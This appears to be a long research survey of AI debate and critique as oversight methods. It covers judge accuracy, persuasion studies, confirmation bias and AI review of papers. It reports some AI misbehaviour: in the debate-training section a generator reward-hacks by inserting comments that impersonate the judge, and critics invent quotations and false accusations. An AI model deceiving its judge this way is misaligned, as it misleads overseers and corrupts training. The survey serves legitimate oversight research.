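Suppose the debate is about the earlier argument that training favours honest AI systems because honesty is simpler. The judge has read the argument and the objection to it, so a debater who quotes either one tells the judge nothing new.

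Quotations would still have some uses. If a critic attributes to the argument a claim that isn't in it, the defender can quote the original wording. In a long document, a critic can quote side by side two contradictory passages that the judge read an hour apart. The single-turn experiment is encouraging because excerpts helped judges who had the whole story, although they had only 90 seconds, which was not enough to read it.

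Other evidence can replace a quotation if the judge can check it. Michael and colleagues expect debates about programs to require running the code, and suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions might propose experiments for the judge to run. In the honesty dispute, the critic could build a small artificial system in which the policy of telling evaluators what they like to hear has a shorter description than the honest policy. Anyone could verify the example, and it would refute the claim that honesty is always simpler. A defender could cite measurements of how existing models represent truth.

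To get from such evidence to the conclusion, someone still has to decide whether the artificial system resembles the ones that companies will train, whether description length is the kind of simplicity that training favours, and how much the objection weakens the argument. No program can mark these judgements as verified, and a quotation from a respected researcher would only establish that the researcher holds a view. Even some QuALITY questions required a little of this kind of judgement, and they caused trouble. In 14 per cent of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

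An opponent's silence is also weaker evidence in a conceptual dispute than in a debate about a story. A debater who has read a short story can search it for a line that refutes a claim. Even so, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 per cent of the debates their judges got wrong. A conceptual argument may have a flaw that nobody has thought of yet. Debaters may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this in 2020, when people debated tricky physics questions and the dishonest side made long arguments whose faulty step neither side could identify. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about stories.

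Finally, the judges in these debates started with no opinion about the stories, whereas people who judge alignment research often have firm views about it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and whether parallel universes exist. The AI judges tended to keep their initial positions, whichever models were debating. They may have ignored good arguments, or the arguments may not have justified a change of position. Without correct answers to check the verdicts against, we cannot tell which.

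## Debate on mathematics, code and science questions the judge can read

Other experiments let the judge read everything the debaters can, which leaves only an ability gap. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both kinds of gap, using 128 questions from each of nine existing tests. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debaters and consultants. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (about equally good), and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

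### Three kinds of question

The tests fell into three families:

- In three *extractive* tests, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, as in the experiments with stories.
- In five *closed* tests, everyone saw the same question and the same two answers. These tests covered exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and graduate-level science.
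- One *multimodal* test had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

A question in the logic test might list facts, including that Fae is a cat, and ask whether Fae is not herbivorous. The two answers are chains of reasoning that a careful reader can check step by step. The wrong one reverses statements by swapping "is" and "is not".

Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three families. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was much less favourable:

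| Questions | Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Extractive | The other three | Better |
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed | GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Closed | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Closed | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |
| Multimodal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

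On the extractive tests, judges did best of all when they simply read the article.

The researchers think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the judge and debaters had equal ability. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the most informative judges, and the researchers conclude that debate helped these judges slightly or not at all. The single significant gain is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons.

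Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so judges might do better with some practice. When the researchers told judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters', which may have been better.

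### When the AI chooses its side

For a more realistic comparison, Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy, their term for the consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. In open debate, one debater defends its own choice and the other opposes it.

On closed questions, the model's own choice was correct 84 per cent of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right equally often but would catch none of its mistakes. In open consultancy, judges behaved rather like this, and were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On closed questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

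Whether that is a good trade depends on what the verdicts are for. Suppose 84 of 100 answers are right, and an opponent helps the judge catch 8 of the 16 wrong ones but also persuades it to reject 10 right ones. Accuracy falls from 84 to 82 per cent, but the judge approves half as many wrong answers. This is slightly worse for someone who just wants answers, but it may be better for someone using the verdicts to train a model, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

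### Correct objections that the judge missed

To see why debate fails, Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-question debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from the logic test, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. The judge was as capable as the debaters but still failed to recognise these flaws.

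The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. The same could easily happen with a word like "simple" in the argument about honest AI systems. But all of these debates went wrong, so they don't show how often judges miss a good objection.

More persuasive debaters also helped the judge less than they had in the experiments with stories. Every debater was more convincing when it argued for the correct answer, but on closed questions that advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy barely changed.

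### Spotting an error and naming it

In most of these experiments, a judge who picks the right answer for a bad reason gets full credit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets that also record what is wrong with each flawed solution. They collected the flaws in different ways:

- For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked and corrected the result.
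- For graduate-level science, experts, most of them with PhDs, revised flawed solutions drafted by GPT-4 to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access.
- For medicine, clinicians reviewed GPT-4's own answers to exam questions and explained what was wrong with them, spending a median of 29 minutes on each.
- For law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language with a strict grammar), at least two experts reviewed every sentence of arguments that a model had written for right and wrong answers.
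- For code, a model inserted bugs and tests confirmed them. Programmers then looked for mistakes in arguments about whether each program worked.

The researchers asked models to decide whether each solution or sentence was sound and, if it was flawed, to say why. Another model then compared the explanation with the expert's. On several datasets they also had human experts do the same tasks:

| Material | Experts' verdicts that were correct | Flaws they correctly identified |
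|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 92% | 60% |
| Law | 90% | 59% |
| Surgery | 91% | 85% |
| Lojban | 92% | 87% |

The best models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, matched or beat the experts on several datasets, though none came close to them on Lojban. Like the experts, the models were sometimes better at detecting that a solution was flawed than at identifying the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did, but was much worse at identifying the error.

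Experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. Their descriptions of the fault matched the recorded one only 26 per cent of the time. A wrong conclusion would have been a clue to an earlier error, but these conclusions were right. Readers of conceptual work usually lack that clue too, because they do not know whether the conclusion is right.

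These datasets also leave out much of what experts dispute. In law and surgery, Recchia and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the sentences from the tests as ambiguous because only one reviewer had objected to them. They also excluded 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. Filtering alignment arguments in a similar way might remove most of the interesting objections.

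### Stronger judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and found larger gains. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. Because the critic can agree, this is closer to critique than to a debate with assigned sides. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

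The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of grids. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can have high accuracy if most answers are right. For each type of answer, right and wrong,

F1 = 2 × correctly labelled / (2 × correctly labelled + wrongly given this label + missed)

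Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score for right answers and its F1 score for wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its F1 is 140/170 = 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The researchers also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself:

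| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

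The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two. In those two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were evidence, and checked less than it had without a critic. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The experiment also cannot show which condition matters more, because the two always occurred together.

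Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Judges in these pairs scored within 3 points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdict. Relying on the critic this heavily is fine if it is honest, as it was here, but the experiment does not show how the same judges would do with a deliberately misleading critic.

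Adding more weak AI judges does not seem to help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven AI judges vote or deliberate, and no arrangement significantly improved their accuracy. Weighted voting did raise human judges' accuracy, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Answer keys can be wrong even for tasks with clear right answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of similar experiments, reports that the team abandoned several code and mathematics datasets because too many of the answers marked correct were wrong.

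### Training debaters to win

These experiments used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a model through debate on competition-style mathematics. A generator solves a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, for example, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

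Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, which is an example of reward hacking. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, eventually in almost every solution, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then held up as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap:

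(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The team considers the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

The critics were less impressive. Some pointed out steps the generator had really skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. The cap also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to 50 words, critics invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. When the generator was allowed to reply, its accuracy returned nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge.

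The team also used the answer key to train critics separately. Critics that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do this well, but critics that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. Recognizing that a solution is wrong and convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong are evidently different skills. According to the DeepMind team, work by Wells and colleagues in the same year also made a model better at mathematics, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

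Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated such training with less compute by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques gave no clear further gain. Letting the solver reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where extra thinking by the solver was more useful than debate. The main analysis covered only 28 questions. The critics had no private space to think, so they often raised and withdrew several false objections before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

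### Objections the judge can check

Strong critics helped most when they gave the judge something smaller to check than the whole solution, such as an input on which a program fails or an example that does not fit the proposed rule in a puzzle. A judge who could not have found such an input or example may still be able to work through it. But in the logic debates that went wrong, even a correct objection to a single step did not help a judge who could not follow that step.

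So a judge who has all the material but lacks the skill to evaluate it can probably benefit from a critic when the objection depends on a step the judge can check. One objection to the argument that training favours honesty is that simplicity depends on representation. This objection is precise, but deciding whether it succeeds may take as much skill as judging the original argument. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break fuzzy judgements into smaller claims that a judge can evaluate more reliably, but they have not tested this.

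## Debate on disputed public claims

Researchers can use public controversies to test debate with judges who have already taken sides, unlike the judges in the experiments with stories. Some disputed claims have an answer in the scientific literature, so researchers can still score the verdicts.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 from an existing dataset, in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another is that the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients. The researchers kept claims that would sound plausible whether true or false, and where existing beliefs might sway people's judgment.

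The judges were 68 people chosen from 650 surveyed in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and was told to put winning ahead of absolute honesty. It could cite reliable and unreliable web pages that the judges could not see, so there was still an information gap. The team kept 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after.

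| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the gaps between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap is not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points from their first answers. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

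It helps to split each change in accuracy into two parts:

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

After debate, mainstream judges changed 15.5 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 8.6 per cent from right to wrong. After consultancy, they corrected almost exactly as many but changed 22.9 per cent from right to wrong. Debate's whole advantage for these judges therefore came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Among sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two methods.

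Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All the consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial answers were only about 2 points more accurate, but careful judges may also learn more from what they read. Their 7-point gain over those initial answers is more trustworthy than the 10-point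 gap between methods, though it also comes from selected judges.

The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so the sceptics' general views did little to lower their accuracy on these claims. Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 61.5 per cent of those who had rated their confidence below 40 per cent, but 33.3 per cent of those who had rated it above 70 per cent. Consultancy corrected 41.9 per cent of judges in the higher confidence range, though the difference from debate may be due to chance.

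### AI models as judges

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on the claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7 per cent, about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3 per cent when the researchers told it to play one of the human judges, using a profile of that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. It rose to 78.5 per cent when the debaters also had that profile.

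The researchers see this as a promising way to supervise advanced models, but it is not clear why it worked. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 67.9 per cent of the time without a profile and 66.1 per cent with one, so giving it a person's profile did not make its verdicts more like that person's. A panel of models playing alignment researchers might be just as poor at predicting what those researchers would decide.

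The study tested its other set of claims, about climate change, only on AI judges. The judges were more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate gave steadier results. About 80 per cent of these claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about that often. No one has yet tested how people with strong opinions about the climate would respond.

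### Judges who already know the model's answer

Rahman and colleagues assigned their advisers a side, so the judges did not learn what the model itself would have answered. In practice, a person checking a model's work usually knows the model's conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with questions on law, medicine and Lojban. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

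In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by accepting the model's answers. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, while the others multiplied them by about 5, so someone who began undecided would rise to 74 per cent instead of 83. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

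The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to look into. The lists did not help. Accuracy was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without. Ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73 per cent.

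Participants' research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. They raised their odds that GPT-4's answer was correct by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But on average they also became more confident in its wrong answers, even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants grew more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no randomly assigned group researched the same questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

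The same could happen to someone reviewing the argument that training favours honest AI systems. The reviewer might check the background claims about training, find them all correct, and become more confident in the conclusion, although none of those claims bears on whether honesty is simpler than deception. Recchia and colleagues worry about the case where a powerful model claims to be aligned and an evaluator who knows how capable it is already expects the claim to be true.

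### Changing minds and correcting them

How easily can AI systems change people's minds? Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI systems shifted opinions further than every group of people they competed with:

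- by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public;
- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people;
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers;
- by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. They still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

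None of these results measures accuracy, because the policy proposals had no answer key. A 10-point shift counts as success whether the policy is wise or foolish. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions show that successful persuasion can reduce accuracy. In 223 sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, and the judge switched sides in 133 of those. By the standards of a persuasion experiment, the consultant was very effective. But 62 of the switches were from wrong to right and 71 from right to wrong, so the judges ended up less accurate than they began.

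Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups and AI versions tested, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People also rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had made things up.

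These persuaders had no opponent, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger of consultancy than of how debate performs. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims. Word limits, which most debate experiments impose, also stop one side from winning by volume. Even with a limit, though, a listener who cannot spot a false claim depends entirely on the opponent to catch it, and refuting a claim often takes more words than making it.

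### What a debate verdict measures

Competitive debating has both opponents and trained judges, but its verdicts don't establish which side is right either. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) collects 32 tournament debates with their official rankings and scores. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare, without internet access, for motions such as whether protest movements should involve religious leaders. Under the judging manual, judges must think like an "ordinary intelligent voter" and disregard specialised concepts that a speaker has not explained. The verdict records which team made the better case to such a voter in that debate, so a team can deserve to win while defending the worse policy.

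A model that predicted these rankings perfectly would therefore have learned to predict the judgments of a panel. The same is true of *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares 23 models' ratings of more than 600 debate speeches with people's ratings and reports that some models agree well with individual raters.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used a formal standard in place of a panel. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5. Supporting arguments raise the score and objections lower it, and an objection counts for less if it has itself met a good reply. For an argument with a single objection, the rule is

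new score = 0.5 × (1 − score of the objection)

Each argument starts with a score of 0.5. An unanswered objection stays at 0.5 and lowers the argument it attacks to 0.25. If someone answers the objection, its score falls to 0.25 and the original argument recovers to 0.375. With the best prompting method, four models from 2024 ranked arguments in moderate agreement with these scores (an average correlation of 0.46 on short debates). But the scores depend only on which arguments attack or support which others, so an unanswered false objection lowers an argument's score as much as a true one.

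### From public health to alignment

Rahman and colleagues took their answer key, and much of the evidence in their debates, from published science. They easily found reliable sources for the true side, but often had to search unreliable websites for material to support the false one. The debater arguing for the truth therefore had better evidence, like the debater with the better quotations in the experiments with stories. In a dispute about whether training favours honest AI systems, both sides could cite careful researchers, and they may disagree about the premises.

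If someone repeated the experiment with 34 researchers who accept the honesty argument and 34 who reject it, they could measure how many changed their minds and whether the two camps moved closer together, but not which changes were corrections and which were mistakes. Agreement would not show that the researchers were right, since nineteenth-century physicists largely agreed that the aether existed, and they were wrong.

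These results still give reason for optimism. Judges who had already taken sides became more accurate after debates between advisers told to put winning first, and sceptics gained as much as anyone else. Seeing both cases also made people less likely to defer to a model that was sometimes wrong. If these benefits come from hearing the other side, they should carry over to alignment. A researcher who has heard the objection about representation would be less likely to accept the honesty argument just because a capable model made it. That would be a reason to prefer debate to a single AI adviser, even if debate never resolved the dispute.

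Debate raised accuracy because mainstream judges switched to the right answer in 43 per cent of the debates where they had started out wrong, and to the wrong answer in only 13 per cent of those where they had started out right. If the two rates were equal, a debate would change minds without making judges any better than a coin toss. On a pessimistic reading, the gap may owe a lot to the better evidence on the true side. Nobody can measure either rate for an alignment dispute. Many judges of such a dispute would also have firm opinions, and debate corrected only a third of the confident errors about COVID-19, even though the science supported the right answer.

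## AI review of research papers and projects

A research paper usually contains some claims that readers can check and others that they have to judge. Suppose researchers test the argument that training favours honest AI systems by training a small model 100 times and counting how often it turns out honest. If their program miscounts, that is an error of execution, and anyone who reruns the program can find it. If the count is right but they wrongly conclude that training would also favour honesty in far more capable systems, that is an error of interpretation, which rerunning the program would not reveal.

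Most tests of AI reviewers use errors of execution, because it is easier to agree on a list of them.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors. They started from withdrawn papers and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it without outside data. Two groups of human annotators then checked these errors.

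Authors have little reason to admit mistakes they did not make, so the errors they have admitted make a good answer key, though it leaves out anything they still dispute. Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are numbers that do not match. Only two concern experimental set-up, and none of the six categories covers wrong conclusions drawn from sound experiments.

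Son and colleagues measured recall (the catch rate) and precision (the share of a model's reports that matched a known error). The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 per cent and a precision of 6.1 per cent.

Some of those 15 may have been real errors that nobody had listed, as happened with the bug reports in *PROBE*. The SPOT team considers this unlikely, because experts who read some of the models' reports found misunderstandings typical of students. Another test suggests that published papers do contain many unlisted mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2 per cent). The researchers and the checker agreed less about which mistakes were substantive. Both labelled 62 of them substantive, but the checker labelled another 14 that way and the researchers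 another 24.

The latest SPOT scores are much higher, though they cover only part of the benchmark. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2 per cent). Google's tool, PAT, found 26 (89.7 per cent) by dividing each paper into parts, examining each part in depth and combining the reports. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

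Comparing 89.7 per cent with o3's 21.1 per cent would exaggerate the progress. Proofs were already o3's best category, and it found 62.6 per cent of proof errors when it had four attempts. Google's grader also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas the original grader was stricter. These figures also measure recall, which a tool can raise by making more complaints.

Responses from authors who tried PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences give some idea of how often it raises false alarms. Among 733 respondents at ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4 per cent said it had found gaps in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix, but only 64.8 per cent described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Authors can use such a tool despite its errors because they know their own proofs well enough to dismiss a bad objection.

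### Errors that researchers planted

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on recent papers with 357 planted errors, ranging from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicts the results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) ran a similar test on ten psychology papers.

| Study | Field | Planted errors | Found by the best reviewer |
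|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | AI | 90 | 60% (one reviewer tested) |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 | 81% |

Different systems miss different errors. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for conceptual work, where the problem with an argument is often something it leaves out. For example, the argument that honesty is simpler than deception leaves out how an AI represents things.

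In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, a small open model trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews found fewer than 3 per cent of the planted errors, even in machine learning. The model's small size may explain the result, but a model can also learn to write text that resembles a review without learning to check a paper.

Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on unaltered papers, but these rates cover only clear-cut complaints. Before counting, the researchers had a model set aside complaints that were open to interpretation. They also left out judgements of significance and novelty because these are harder to quantify. Although the rates look far better than SPOT's precision, they are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI reviewer is wrong when it objects to a paper's conclusions.

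Planted errors can affect a paper's conclusions. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors that each invalidate a key claim, and *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, reports that 57 of 58 sampled errors were valid. But these errors, like the planted mistakes Carlsmith suggests, don't include the objections that experts disagree about.

### Feedback on peer reviews

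Human peer reviewers look for mistakes, but they also judge whether a result matters and whether it supports the paper's conclusions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews, about an hour after each was submitted, to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments, which were not used in acceptance decisions.

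*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports a trial of AI feedback in which 27 per cent of reviewers revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer, and assessors judged them more informative. Reviewers also took a more active part in the later discussion with authors. Because the trial was randomised, the AI feedback very probably caused these changes, but they do not show that the reviews became more accurate. A reviewer who adds 80 words explaining why "the experiments are weak" makes the review more informative even if that criticism is wrong.

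Conference decisions would be a poor standard for checking AI reviews. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

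### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a more careful judgement of AI research than conferences provide. They took the central question of an unpublished paper, gave it to an AI agent, and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent produced. The authors had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not look up their answer. The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

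- The Personas paper asks whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate, and to justify the design.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing servers and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote complete papers with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that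 an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

In the Personas project, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting its typical words. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this measure "weak and potentially circular", because a model can pick up a vocabulary without acquiring much of a personality. The paper also reported that its approach worked no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

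The TabPFN project contains an almost pure error of interpretation. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better as an alarm than methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He accepted the result, since those signals fail in his experience too, but rejected the conclusion. The paper also offered an alternative detector, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones.

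### Faults that AI reviewers had already named

An automated critic could have named the main faults, and in fact one did. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Its last reviews overlap a great deal with the authors' criticisms:

| Project | Original author's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
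| Personas | Counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not show that none can work | Failure on six statistics "does not establish no advantage" |
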